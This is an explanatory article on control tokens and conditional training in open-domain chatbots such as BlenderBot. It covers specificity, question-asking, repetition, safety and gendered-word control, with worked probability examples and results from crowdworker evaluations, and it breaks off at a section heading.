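# Control tokens for safety, style and specificity in open-domain dialogue models

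## What a control token is and how a dialogue model learns to use one

A control token is a label that a developer adds to the input of a text-generating model to name a property the output should have. In an open-domain dialogue model (a chatbot trained to converse on any subject), the label might be "safe", "calm" or "very specific". During training, each example reply comes with the label that fits it, and the model learns to write replies that match the label. After training, the developer fixes the label at the desired value while people chat with the bot. Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers, many of them at Facebook AI Research, tried this method on dull replies, offensive replies, gendered wording and other properties. Their papers call the label a control code, a marker or a control variable. The property it names is called the attribute, and the method is called conditional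 training.

### The chatbots and their faults

Chatbots of this period learned in two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict a message from the ones before it, using a very large collection of public exchanges from a site such as Reddit or Twitter. It was then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of conversations that paid crowdworkers had written for the purpose.

Several experiments with control tokens started from BST 2.7B, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook released in April 2020. The company's announcement, Meta AI's *state of the art open source chatbot*, presented BlenderBot as the largest open-domain chatbot so far. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pre-trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each paired with the thread that led up to it, after removing comments that were by known bots,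 contained links, or were too far down a thread. Reddit was a common choice of training data. For example, DialoGPT, a chatbot that extends the language model GPT-2, learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges dating from 2005 to 2017, according to *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021).

Reddit threads are noisy group discussions, so Roller and colleagues fine-tuned on four crowdsourced datasets that are closer to two people talking. In ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), strangers get to know each other. In Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens. In Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000), people discuss a topic with access to the encyclopaedia. Blended Skill Talk (76,000), the "BST" in the model's name, mixes all of these. Together they contain 460,000 utterances, about one for every three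 thousand Reddit comments. By August 2022, the fine-tuning data for a successor had grown to roughly 4 million examples, though these trained several separate modules (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

The dataset for ConvAI2, a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, is a version of the earlier PersonaChat dataset. Each participant in PersonaChat gets a persona made up of a few traits, such as being left-handed or liking spring, and the pair chat in character for six to eight turns. The training set has 8,939 conversations and 955 personas. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues pre-trained a chatbot much smaller than BlenderBot on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and responses, then fine-tuned it on the ConvAI2 dataset.

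Models trained like this reproduced patterns in their data and also developed faults of their own. See and colleagues' baseline gave answers like "I like all kinds of music" and kept repeating itself from one turn to the next. Roller and colleagues note that larger models are less dull and repetitive but still have both problems. One simple remedy they used was to prevent BlenderBot from ending a reply before its twentieth token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and human judges preferred the result by 83% to 17%.

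Offensive language came more directly from the data. Roller and colleagues ran a safety classifier, a separate model that detects offensive messages, on replies to Reddit threads. It flagged 18.5% of human-written replies and 17.8% of replies from a 90-million-parameter model pre-trained only on Reddit. Fine-tuning on the crowdsourced chat lowered the model's rate to 9.5%. When the prompts were ConvAI2 conversations, fine-tuning lowered the rate from 12.1% to 1.6%. The classifier makes mistakes, so these rates are estimates. Cleaning the training data would not have fully solved the problem either, because such models tend to copy language, including insults, from the conversation they are replying to.

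The training data contained good and bad replies, terse and chatty ones, kind and hostile ones, and a single model had to imitate them all. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) compare the result to a chameleon. Labels let developers keep all the data while choosing which kind of reply the model should imitate.

### Where the idea came from

Summarisation models used control inputs before dialogue models did, because people who want a summary usually know how long it should be. Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, trained a model to write headlines using 3.6 million pairs of news sentences and headlines, with the length of each headline as an extra input. At test time, the user supplied the length. For summaries of 50 or 75 bytes, this generally worked better than cruder methods,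 such as preventing the model from ending its output early and cutting the text off at the limit.

Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, used tokens to control the length of a summary. They sorted their training summaries into ten bins by length, invented a special word for each bin, and put the matching word in front of each article. A reader could then request a length by choosing one of these words. Other invented words let the reader request a summary focused on a particular person or place, or one in the house style of CNN or the Daily Mail.

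Politeness was an early use of control tokens in dialogue. In *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, Niu and Bansal (2018) put a politeness label before each conversation from a set of film scripts and set the label's strength using a classifier's score for the reply. Human judges rated the labelled model 3.63 out of 5 for politeness, against 3.11 for the same model without labels, and reply quality was nearly the same (3.39 against 3.42). Niu and Bansal cite a precedent in machine translation by Rico Sennrich and colleagues, who used labels in 2016 to choose between formal and informal German.

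The best-known precursor is CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters from Salesforce Research. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, labeled each stretch of training text by its source, so they needed no classifier. The

 sources included Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, particular subreddits and the web addresses of pages, and each stretch of text opened with its code. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a gory scene under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's rating under the Reviews code. CTRL learned its codes during pre-training on general text, whereas the chatbot researchers mostly added theirs during fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

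### The training recipe

Conditional training starts by labelling every reply in the fine-tuning data with a value for the attribute. With hundreds of thousands of replies, a program has to assign the labels. A one-line rule is enough for some attributes. See and colleagues, for example, counted a reply as a question if it contained a question mark. Other attributes need a classifier. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used a safety classifier to mark each reply Safe or Unsafe. Smith and colleagues trained a style classifier on conversations about photographs, in which crowdworkers had written in a prescribed style, and then applied it to BlenderBot's fine-tuning sets, which had no style labels. One labelled dataset is therefore enough, even if the chatbot is trained on different data. If the classifier mislabels a reply, the chatbot learns from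 the wrong label.

Many attributes vary by degree, but a token is either present or absent, so the usual solution is to divide the scale into buckets, each with its own token. Fan and colleagues chose length bins that each held about the same number of documents, and See and colleagues split specificity scores into ten buckets in the same way, so that no token was short of examples.

Bucketing loses information, as Niu and Bansal's results show. Their main model had a single label, and they multiplied its vector (the list of numbers that represents the label inside the network) by a politeness score between 0 and 1. At settings of 1, 0.5 and 0, judges rated the replies 3.70, 3.15 and 1.19 for politeness. An earlier version with separate tokens for polite, neutral and rude scored 3.52, 3.09 and 2.93, so its rude replies were barely ruder than its neutral ones. These results cover one attribute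 in one small model, and the Facebook researchers still used discrete tokens.

Once the labels are in place, training goes on much as before. Write $x$ for the context (the conversation so far, plus the bot's persona if it has one), $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply, and $z$ for the control token. See and colleagues minimise

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

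This is the ordinary loss for a text-generating model, the average negative log-probability of each token in the human reply, with $z$ added to the model's input. Training started from the finished baseline chatbot, with small random values for the few new parameters, and continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving.

The model learns to use $z$ because the labeller derived it from the reply the model has to predict, so $z$ helps with the prediction. Nothing in the formula rewards safety or calm. If the context already reveals the label, the label adds little information, and training does little to make the model use it. Length is a useful label because it is hard to infer from the context. Fan and colleagues observe that even people find it hard to predict how long a summary will be. Their model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures the words shared with a human summary,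 rose from 37.73 to 39.16 when the model was given the true length marker.

At test time there is no human reply to label, so the developer picks $z$. Xu and colleagues fixed it to Safe, and See and colleagues kept one setting throughout a conversation. A fixed setting will sometimes suit the context poorly. Niu and Bansal give the example of someone asking your name, where the normal answer is just the name and an elaborately polite one sounds absurd.

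The token can enter the network in several places. The easiest method is to add it to the input as an extra word, either at the front, as Fan and colleagues did, or at the end of the conversation so far, as Smith and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did. It can also replace the start symbol, the dummy token from which the decoder (the part of the network that writes the reply) begins. See and colleagues got the best results by feeding it in again at every decoder step, as a vector of ten numbers joined to the decoder's usual input. They say that joining on several such vectors can control several attributes at once.

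Repeating the label may help because their chatbot was an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries information forward in a running memory, and a label supplied only once may fade from that memory before the reply is finished. Kikuchi and colleagues had tested something similar in summarization, giving one model the remaining length at every step and another the total length once, at the start. The first model scored higher on ROUGE-1 for 75-byte summaries (26.73 to 25.87), and the second scored higher for 50-byte summaries (20.87 to 20.78). Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak support at best. Repetition probably helps less in BlenderBot, which is a Transformer and can directly use the whole input, including a token at the end of the history, at every step of writing. Niu and Bansal report that putting the label at the front or back of the input made little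 difference, though their encoder read the input in both directions.

### What the token does to the probabilities

Suppose training goes perfectly, so that the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies in the labelled data. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the token exactly:

$$P(y \mid x, z) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)} \;\propto\; P(y \mid x)\cdot P(z \mid x, y).$$

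$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the reply without any token. $P(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the labeller would give that reply the label $z$. The denominator is the same for every reply and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, a user says that their boss shouted at them today, and the model has only three replies to choose from.

| Reply | Without a token | Chance of the label "safe" | Product | With "safe" | With "unsafe" |
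|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds rough. What happened?" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| "Bosses are the worst." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| "He's an idiot, like all managers." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

The products in the "safe" case add up to 0.62, and dividing each by 0.62 gives the column headed "With 'safe'". For "unsafe" the same sum uses the chances 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. (A classifier gives any one sentence a definite verdict, so each row is best read as a family of similar wordings, of which the classifier passes nine in ten, half, or one in ten.)

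A control token multiplies the probability of each reply by some factor, so a reply with probability zero stays at zero whatever the token. The token can therefore only reweight replies that the training data already support. For example, if the training conversations contain no graceful way to deflect an insult, adding a "safe" token will not make the model produce one.

The token can raise a reply's probability by at most a factor of $1/P(z \mid x)$, which in the example is 1/0.62, or about 1.6. When nearly every reply would earn the label anyway, as in friendly small talk, the token barely changes the probability of most replies and mainly makes the few that wouldn't earn it much less likely. A rare label can raise a reply's probability much more, but then the model has few examples from which to learn what the label means.

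A control token's effect also depends on how the chatbot picks its reply. BlenderBot uses beam search, which keeps the most promising partial replies at each step and then outputs the reply with the highest score. A token that shifts the probabilities therefore changes the output only if it moves a different reply to the top. In the example, the sympathetic question ranks first with or without the "safe" token, so a user would see no difference. The "unsafe" token changes the order, and the chatbot would output the insult.

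For 100 news articles, Fan and colleagues used a marker to request a summary that mentioned a particular person, place or other named entity. When the name came from the first three sentences of the article, the summary included it 61% of the time, against 15% for the model without the marker. For names taken from anywhere in the article, the rates were 34% and 8%. The marker raised the rate about fourfold in both cases, so the resulting rate was higher for names that the model was more likely to include without it. Fan and colleagues likewise report that the model struggled with names that a human summariser would have been unlikely to mention.

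A real network can differ from the ideal in two ways. It can generalise beyond its examples, giving some probability to a reply that never occurs in the data. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet subreddit with the codes for translation, and CTRL produced coherent text over several translated lines. These samples are hand-picked, but they show that the rule that a control token adds no new replies applies to the ideal distribution, not necessarily to real networks. The formula also depends on the model having learned the link between label and reply, and for some attributes it never does.

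### How the experiments measure success

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, using the same loss as in training but measured on conversations that the model has not trained on. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. See and colleagues' baseline had a perplexity of 26.83 on PersonaChat. Fine-tuning lowered BST 2.7B's perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98, averaged over its four datasets. The two models' scores are not comparable, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Roller and colleagues warn against comparing even their own small model with their larger ones. They add that two models with the same perplexity can converse very differently if they use different methods to choose words.

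F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the one a person gave. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply) and recall (the share of the human's words that occur in the model's). If the human wrote "I have two dogs and three cats" and the model wrote "I have one dog", the shared words are "I" and "have", so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/7, and F1 is 0.36. See and colleagues' baseline scored 17.02 on a scale of 100, which placed it fourth of 26 in the ConvAI2 competition. The example also shows a weakness of F1, because the two shared words are the least interesting ones. A good reply can share no words with the human one, and See and colleagues cite work that found little or no correlation between word overlap and human judgements of dialogue.

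The experiments rely on engagingness, human judges' rating of how much they enjoyed a conversation or would like to continue it. In ConvAI2, a crowdworker chatted with the bot and then answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. See and colleagues kept that scale, while Smith and colleagues used one from 1 to 5. Roller and colleagues showed judges two complete conversations side by side and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation; BlenderBot won 75% of these comparisons against Meena, a Google chatbot of similar size. Because the scales and judges differ, a 3.1 from See and colleagues can't be compared directly with a 4.0 from Smith and colleagues. The useful comparison is between models with and without the token in the same experiment.

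## Tokens for specificity and question-asking in PersonaChat chatbots

Dull replies are common in chat data because they fit almost any message. *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) studied 3.8 million pairs of posts and comments from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The most frequent comment, "Must support! Cheer!", appeared in reply to 1,216 different posts. A model trained on such data gives comments like this a high probability whatever the post is about.

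Zhang and colleagues gave the model a specificity setting that can take any value from 0 (most general) to 1 (most specific). Because the setting is continuous, it isn't a token, and the network has separate components to handle it. Every word in the vocabulary gets a second vector, which the network converts into a specificity score between 0 and 1. At each step, the network combines each word's ordinary probability with a second one that follows a bell curve centred on the setting, so words whose scores lie near the setting gain the most.

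Training a model to follow a specificity setting requires a specificity label for every comment. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds. The first was based on the frequency of the whole comment, on the assumption that general comments recur often. It didn't work. Over 10,000 test posts, the model used 5,397 different words with the setting at 0 and 5,258 with it at 1. Even in a dataset this large, a general comment may occur only a few times, so its frequency is a poor measure of how general it is. The second label was based on the rarest word in the comment, and with it the count rose from 1,038 different words at 0 to 11,588 at 1.

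Three judges then rated comments on 300 posts. With the control set to 1, they found 42.5% of the comments relevant and informative, compared with 29.3% for an ordinary model. The share of trivial comments fell from 25.3% to 14.3%, while the share of irrelevant or ungrammatical ones hardly changed (45.4% to 43.2%).

These ratings covered single comments, which may be good even if a chatbot repeats itself or never asks a question. See and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers hold whole conversations with chatbots. The researchers tried to control four attributes: specificity, question-asking, repetition, and how closely a reply relates to the partner's last remark. For each one, they tried both control tokens and weighted decoding, which changes the scores of certain words as the model generates text.

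### One setting for a whole conversation

The chatbot was a two-layer LSTM with attention, which lets the decoder use any part of the input. Its beam search kept 20 partial replies at each step. See and colleagues represented the control token as a vector of ten numbers, a length they chose by trial and error.

Most earlier work had set the control separately for each sentence, which would require a second system to decide on every turn whether to ask a question. See and colleagues use one setting for the whole conversation, which fixes how often the bot should ask questions and leaves the timing to the model. They report that the model generally timed its questions well.

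The code is public, and its documentation, ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue*, describes two token models, one for specificity and one for questions. To request questions in 70% of replies, a user adds "question:7" to the command that starts the chatbot.

### Measuring specificity by rare words

See and colleagues treated a reply as specific if it used rare words. Let $R$ be the number of replies in the dataset and $c_w$ the number of them that contain the word $w$. The inverse document frequency (IDF) of the word, and its normalised version (NIDF), are

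$$\text{IDF}(w)=\log\frac{R}{c_w},\qquad \text{NIDF}(w)=\frac{\text{IDF}(w)-\text{IDF}_{\min}}{\text{IDF}_{\max}-\text{IDF}_{\min}}.$$

The minimum and maximum are over all words in the vocabulary, so the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1.

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 replies. The most common word, "I", occurs in 600 of them, and the rarest words occur in one each. "Like" occurs in 200 and "beekeeping" in 2. With natural logarithms:

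| Word | Replies containing it | IDF | NIDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 600 | 0.51 | 0 |
| "like" | 200 | 1.61 | 0.17 |
| "beekeeping" | 2 | 6.21 | 0.89 |
| rarest words | 1 | 6.91 | 1 |

The NIDF of "like" is (1.61 − 0.51)/(6.91 − 0.51) = 0.17. The logarithm keeps very rare words from dominating the scale. For example, "beekeeping" is a hundred times rarer than "like", but its NIDF is only about five times as high.

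The specificity of a reply is the mean NIDF of its words. "I like beekeeping" scores (0 + 0.17 + 0.89)/3 = 0.35. Zhang and colleagues had found that using only the rarest word's score worked best in their system, and they reasoned that one specific word is enough to make a comment specific. By that measure, "I like beekeeping" would score near the top of the scale. The mean is lower when a reply surrounds its one rare word with common ones.

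See and colleagues sorted the training replies by this mean into ten equal buckets, numbered from 0 (replies with the most common words) to 9 (replies with the rarest).

As intended, the mean NIDF of the chatbot's replies on held-out conversations rose from 0.148 with the token for bucket 0 to 0.246 with the token for bucket 9. People's replies averaged 0.212, close to the chatbot's 0.216 at bucket 7.

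The same token also changed how often the chatbot asked questions, from 48.8% of replies at bucket 0 to 8.5% at bucket 9. This is probably because questions are full of common words such as "do", "you" and "what", so few of them reach the top buckets. Conditional training teaches the model to imitate whatever the replies in a bucket have in common, including properties the developer didn't mean to control.

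### Weighted decoding compared with the token

Weighted decoding leaves the trained model alone and changes the score of each candidate word as beam search builds the reply:

$$\text{score}(w) = \text{score so far} + \log P(w \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}) + \sum_i w_i\, f_i(w).$$

Each feature $f_i$ assigns a number to the word, and the developer chooses the feature's weight $w_i$. For specificity, the feature is the word's NIDF, so a positive weight favours rare words and a negative one favours common words.

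The scores are logarithms, so adding a bonus to a word's score multiplies its probability. At a weight of 4, the rarest word gains a factor of $e^4$, about 55, over the most common. At a weight of 10, the factor is about 22,000, large enough to outweigh nearly any difference in the probabilities the model assigns to words based on context. The bonus applies at every word. By contrast, with ten equal buckets and a context that gives no hint of the bucket, a control token can raise the probability of a whole reply at most tenfold in the ideal case.

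Weights from −10 to 8 moved the mean NIDF from 0.111 to 0.404, a range about three times as wide as the token's. See and colleagues give an example in which the user mentions studying law. Without specificity control, the chatbot answers "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of −5, it says only "Oh". A weight of 3 adds a sensible question about how long the user has been studying. At 7, the reply is "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it is a string of unrelated foreign words. Replies controlled by the token stay sensible throughout but change less. At bucket 8, the chatbot says "That sounds like a rewarding career!", and at bucket 4 it gives the same answer as it does without control.

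In weighted decoding, the weight at which replies stop making sense varies between messages, so no single weight is safe for all of them. A control token carries less of this risk because the model has learned what human replies in each bucket look like. However, weighted decoding needs no retraining or labelled examples, and the weight can take any value. Its drawbacks are slower replies and the need to express the attribute as a property of single words.

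### Eleven buckets for questions

Scoring individual words is a poor way to control question-asking. See and colleagues tried a feature that picked out the question mark and words such as "how", "what" and "who". A negative weight penalised harmless statements like "I'm learning how to knit", and a positive one could produce "Who? When? How?" When they tested chatbots with people, they controlled question-asking only with the token.

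See and colleagues controlled question-asking with eleven equal-sized buckets of replies, numbered 0 to 10. Questions make up $i/10$ of the replies in bucket $i$, so bucket 0 has none, bucket 3 has 30%, and bucket 10 has only questions. They assigned replies to buckets at random, subject to these proportions. A label for whether each reply contains a question mark would have given the developer only two settings, always and never, and neither suits a whole conversation.

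The PersonaChat data can't fill such buckets directly. In the held-out conversations, 28.8% of human replies contain a question mark, and the training conversations are presumably similar. Suppose there are 1,000 replies, of which 288 are questions and 712 are not. The average proportion over the eleven buckets is

$$\frac{0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + \cdots + 1}{11} = 0.5,$$

so equal buckets that used every reply once would need 500 questions. There are 212 too few. One solution is to use all 288 questions with only 288 of the other replies, which discards 424 replies, or 42% of the data. Another is to keep all 712 other replies and use each question about two and a half times.

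See and colleagues don't say which they did, in either the paper or its appendix. See's doctoral thesis, *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (2021), describes the buckets in the same words. The choice affects how much data the model learns from, but not what the token means.

Within a bucket, the label gives only the odds that a reply is a question. Bucket 7 has seven questions for every three other replies. For a model trained perfectly on the balanced pool, Bayes' rule gives

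$$\text{odds}(\text{question} \mid x, z=i) = \text{odds}(\text{question} \mid x)\times\frac{i}{10-i}.$$

Suppose that, without a token, 20% of replies would be questions when the user has just asked something, and 80% when the user has just finished a story. Setting the token to 7 multiplies the odds of a question by 7/3, raising these figures to 37% and 90%. The chatbot asks more questions in both contexts, but still asks them more often after a story, where they fit better.

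The average of 37% and 90% is about 64%, which is below the token's 70%. At bucket 1, the two contexts would give 3% and 31%, an average of 17% instead of 10%. The formula therefore moves the overall rate towards the middle when the same token applies to every context. The chatbot's measured rates at these settings, with repetition control, were 65.7% and 17.3%. The close match is partly luck, since the contexts are invented and both beam search and repetition control also change the rate. But even a model that follows its training perfectly can produce a different rate from the one its token specifies.

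Without repetition control, the chatbot's question rate ranged from 1.40% at the token's lowest setting to 97.72% at its highest, nearly the full possible range. This control was useful because, without a token, the search method pushed the rate far above or below the human rate of 28.8%. The chatbot asked questions in 80.87% of replies under beam search and in 6.46% under greedy search, which picks the single most likely word at each step.

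When See and colleagues switched on repetition control, the top question-asking setting produced questions in only 79.67% of replies. This control penalises any pair of words that the chatbot has used in an earlier reply. Many questions need the same pairs, such as "do you" and "what is", so after a few questions the penalty made it hard to ask another.

They fixed this by removing the word-pair penalty from beam search and using it afterwards to rank the finished candidate replies. The question rate at the top setting rose to 99.54%. Repetition also rose, with 7.64% of word pairs repeating earlier ones, compared with 1.27% before the fix and 4.65% in human conversations.

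### Two attributes the tokens could not control

Repetition was the baseline's worst fault. Under beam search, 46.85% of its word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier replies, ten times the human rate. To fix this with a control token, See and colleagues measured how much each training reply overlapped with the same speaker's earlier ones, divided the scores into buckets, and trained as usual. The token failed because people rarely repeat themselves heavily, so there were too few repetitive examples to learn from.

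A developer only wants the low-repetition setting, but nearly every training reply would earn the "low repetition" label, so the label has little effect. Abigail See notes in a blog post about the study that the training data also lacked the severe repetition that the chatbot itself produced, so the model had no examples of the fault it was supposed to avoid.

Weighted decoding doesn't need examples, because a program can check whether a word would repeat something. See and colleagues wrote five such checks for words or word pairs from the chatbot's earlier replies, the reply in progress, and the partner's messages. A weight of −3.5 cuts a word's probability to about 3% of its former value, and a weight of minus infinity bans the word. Their standard setting penalised word pairs from earlier replies at −3.5 and banned the chatbot from reusing any of its own content words. Repeated pairs fell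 to 0.73%, well below the human rate.

Controlling relatedness failed for a different reason. The baseline often ignored what its partner had said and asked something like "Do you have any pets?" See and colleagues represented the partner's last remark and the reply as vectors, measured their cosine similarity, which is higher when the two are closer in meaning, and divided this score into buckets too. There were enough examples this time, but the model learned only a very weak link between the token and the relatedness of its replies.

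See and colleagues conclude that their model could learn simple properties of a reply, such as whether it contains a question mark, but not how the reply relates to the input. A question token can make question words and question marks more likely in much the same way in every conversation. A relatedness token would have to make different words more likely after each message, such as "espresso" after a remark about coffee or "sorry" after news of a death. The model therefore has to combine the token with the meaning of the message, which is harder to learn from small improvements in the training loss.

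These results come from one small LSTM, so they don't show that tokens in general can't control such relations. Researchers later trained tokens for the relation between a reply and its source text. Others blamed the way the attributes entered the network. *Neural Response Generation with Meta-Words* (2019) calls See and colleagues' method a simple heuristic and replaces it with a memory module for tracking several requested attributes at once, which it claims expresses them more accurately.

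Weighted decoding again worked where the token did not. It gave each candidate word a bonus based on the word's similarity to the partner's last remark. Asked "Do you go get coffee often", the uncontrolled chatbot answered "I do, when I am not playing the piano." With the bonus at a weight of 5, it said "I do, usually at starbucks", and at a weight of 11 it listed drinks.

### What crowdworkers thought of the chatbots

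See and colleagues tested 28 configurations, each with over 100 crowdworkers, and also had crowdworkers chat with one another for comparison. After six turns, the crowdworker answered eight questions. Two were about overall quality (how enjoyable the conversation was and whether the partner seemed to be a bot or a human), and the others were about repetition, interest, making sense, fluency, listening and inquisitiveness. The scores below are statistically adjusted for judges who were generally harsh or lenient. Their standard deviations are about 0.1, so differences of that size mean little.

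The table shows the results for specificity. Every chatbot in it also has repetition control.

| Specificity control | Mean NIDF | Replies with a question | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 50.0% | 2.82 |
| Token, bucket 0 | 0.148 | 48.8% | 2.93 |
| Token, bucket 2 | 0.177 | 50.6% | 2.74 |
| Token, bucket 4 | 0.192 | 29.5% | 2.80 |
| Token, bucket 7 | 0.216 | 16.5% | 2.91 |
| Token, bucket 9 | 0.246 | 8.5% | 2.78 |
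| Weighted decoding, −10 | 0.111 | 33.6% | 2.41 |
| Weighted decoding, −4 | 0.150 | 44.9% | 2.76 |
| Weighted decoding, 4 | 0.212 | 45.5% | 2.96 |
| Weighted decoding, 6 | 0.255 | 39.4% | 2.91 |
| Weighted decoding, 8 | 0.404 | 26.7% | 2.39 |

With weighted decoding, engagingness rises as word rarity approaches the human level and falls sharply once the replies stop making sense. Engagingness shows no such pattern across the specificity token's settings. See and colleagues single out bucket 7 as an improvement over the baseline, but bucket 0, the most generic setting, scored slightly higher, so the token's scores aren't good evidence that specificity helps.

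The weak result for interest surprised See and colleagues, because they expected rarer words to make a chatbot less boring. They tested this more directly by showing crowdworkers pairs of conversations from the main study and asking which speaker was more interesting. Each pair compared a chatbot with specificity control to the chatbot with only repetition control. After removing careless judges, they had about 300 judgements per comparison.

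| Specificity control | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Weighted decoding, 6 | 84.1% |
| Weighted decoding, 4 | 75.5% |
| Token, bucket 7 | 56.2% |

All three results are statistically significant, though the token's only barely is. With 300 judgements, chance alone moves such a percentage by about three points in either direction, and 56.2% is roughly twice that far above an even split. The token at bucket 7 and weighted decoding at a weight of 4 produce words of almost the same average rarity, so rarity can't explain the gap between them. Questions may explain part of it, since the token's chatbot asked one in 16.5% of its replies and the other chatbot in 45.5%. The most interesting setting, a weight of 6, also lowered the score for making sense from 3.58 to 3.41 and fluency from 3.53 to 3.34.

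The question token did better with the judges:

| Question control | Intended rate | Actual rate | Engagingness | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| Token, 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 |
| Token, 1 | 10% | 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
| Token, 4 | 40% | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 |
| Token, 7 | 70% | 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 |
| Token, 10 | 100% | 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 |
| Token, 10, with the repair | 100% | 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 |

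The chatbot rated most engaging asked questions in 65.7% of its replies, more than twice the human rate, while the one rated best at listening asked them in 48.9%. These were the best of six settings, so the optimal rates may differ. The listening result is also shaky, because the chatbot without a token asked questions at nearly the same rate (50.0%) but scored 3.10 for listening, compared with 3.24 for the best. Something other than the question rate, perhaps only noise, accounts for that gap.

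Only 11.9% of crowdworkers who talked to the chatbot with the 99.5% question rate complained that it asked too many questions. But the task in PersonaChat is to get to know each other, and See and colleagues warn that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary conversation.

The chatbot at setting 7 had an unadjusted engagingness score of 3.1, equal to that of Lost in Conversation, the winner of ConvAI2. The winner used OpenAI's GPT, a 12-layer Transformer pre-trained on about 985 million words of books, while See and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM trained on about 79 million words of Twitter messages. They call the tie a rough indication of similar quality, since the two evaluations differed in details such as the number of turns and the personas. The chatbot still seemed less human than real people did, scoring 2.35 on that measure compared with their 3.35.

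About three quarters of the improvement in engagingness came from weighted decoding, which suppressed repetition while the chatbot wrote its replies and required no token. The beam-search baseline scored 2.29. Repetition control raised this to 2.82, and adding the question token raised it to 2.99, close to the 3.04 that people received. Weighted decoding also produced the highest engagingness score among the specificity settings and won the comparisons for interest by much larger margins. The token was clearly better only for controlling question-asking.

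Even the question token's gain is less certain given the results of another of the 28 configurations. For the relatedness experiments, See and colleagues added two more bans to stop the chatbot from parroting: it could not repeat a word pair within a reply or copy a word pair from its partner. With these bans and no bonus for relatedness, the chatbot scored 2.97 for engagingness, almost the same as the best token model. It also scored higher than any other chatbot for making sense (3.70) and for seeming human (2.62). See and colleagues noticed this too late to test their tokens on this stronger baseline, so nobody knows how much the question token would have improved it.

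The relatedness bonus didn't help. See and colleagues had read 100 sample replies and judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner. But crowdworkers rated the chatbot a slightly worse listener with the bonus than without it (3.13 against 3.21), and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. See and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers are less tolerant of slight nonsense than the researchers are, and more tolerant of a bland change of subject. In one conversation, the chatbot connected "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, with Mickey Mouse.

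Finding good settings took many hours of chatting and paid evaluation, and See doubts that tuning attributes by hand is a scalable way to build a chatbot. She also has second thoughts about using beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, in the 2018 experiments. Later work identified this kind of search as a major cause of dull and repetitive text. Choosing words at random from the most likely candidates may avoid much of the problem. See and colleagues didn't test their controls with that method, so part of the improvement may have come from correcting problems that beam search caused.

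## Tokens for gendered words

A program can check a reply for gendered words as easily as for a question mark, so gendered words are a promising attribute for a control token. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) tried such a token on chatbots trained on LIGHT, a set of conversations between characters in a fantasy adventure game. Crowdworkers wrote a short persona for each character, such as a farmer or a witch, and then played the characters in pairs.

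Of the gendered words in LIGHT, such as "king" and "queen", 73.4% are male, compared with 69.8% on Reddit and 50.1% in ConvAI2. LIGHT has 258 male characters and 159 female ones, though most of its characters have no stated gender. Many of the female characters are described mainly as somebody's wife, and the personas refer to men nearly three times as often as to women.

A Transformer fine-tuned on these conversations exaggerated the imbalance. Even when the human reply contained only female gendered words, 78% of the gendered words in the model's replies were male. After a character gave her name as Abigail, the model answered, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

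### Four bins from a word list

Dinan and colleagues merged several published lists of gendered words and checked every reply against the merged list. They sorted the replies into four bins by whether they contained female words, male words, both or neither, and gave each bin its own token. The examples below are invented, and the shares are from LIGHT's test conversations.

| Bin | Example | Share of replies |
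|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | "The well is dry again." | 60.7% |
| Male only | "The king is waiting." | 27.2% |
| Female only | "The queen is waiting." | 7.6% |
| Both | "The king and queen are waiting." | 4.6% |

The token marks which kinds of gendered word a reply contains but not how many, so a reply with one "king" gets the same token as a reply with five. The token goes after the conversation so far, and setting it to "no gendered words" at test time should make the chatbot gender-neutral.

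### The token compared with changes to the data

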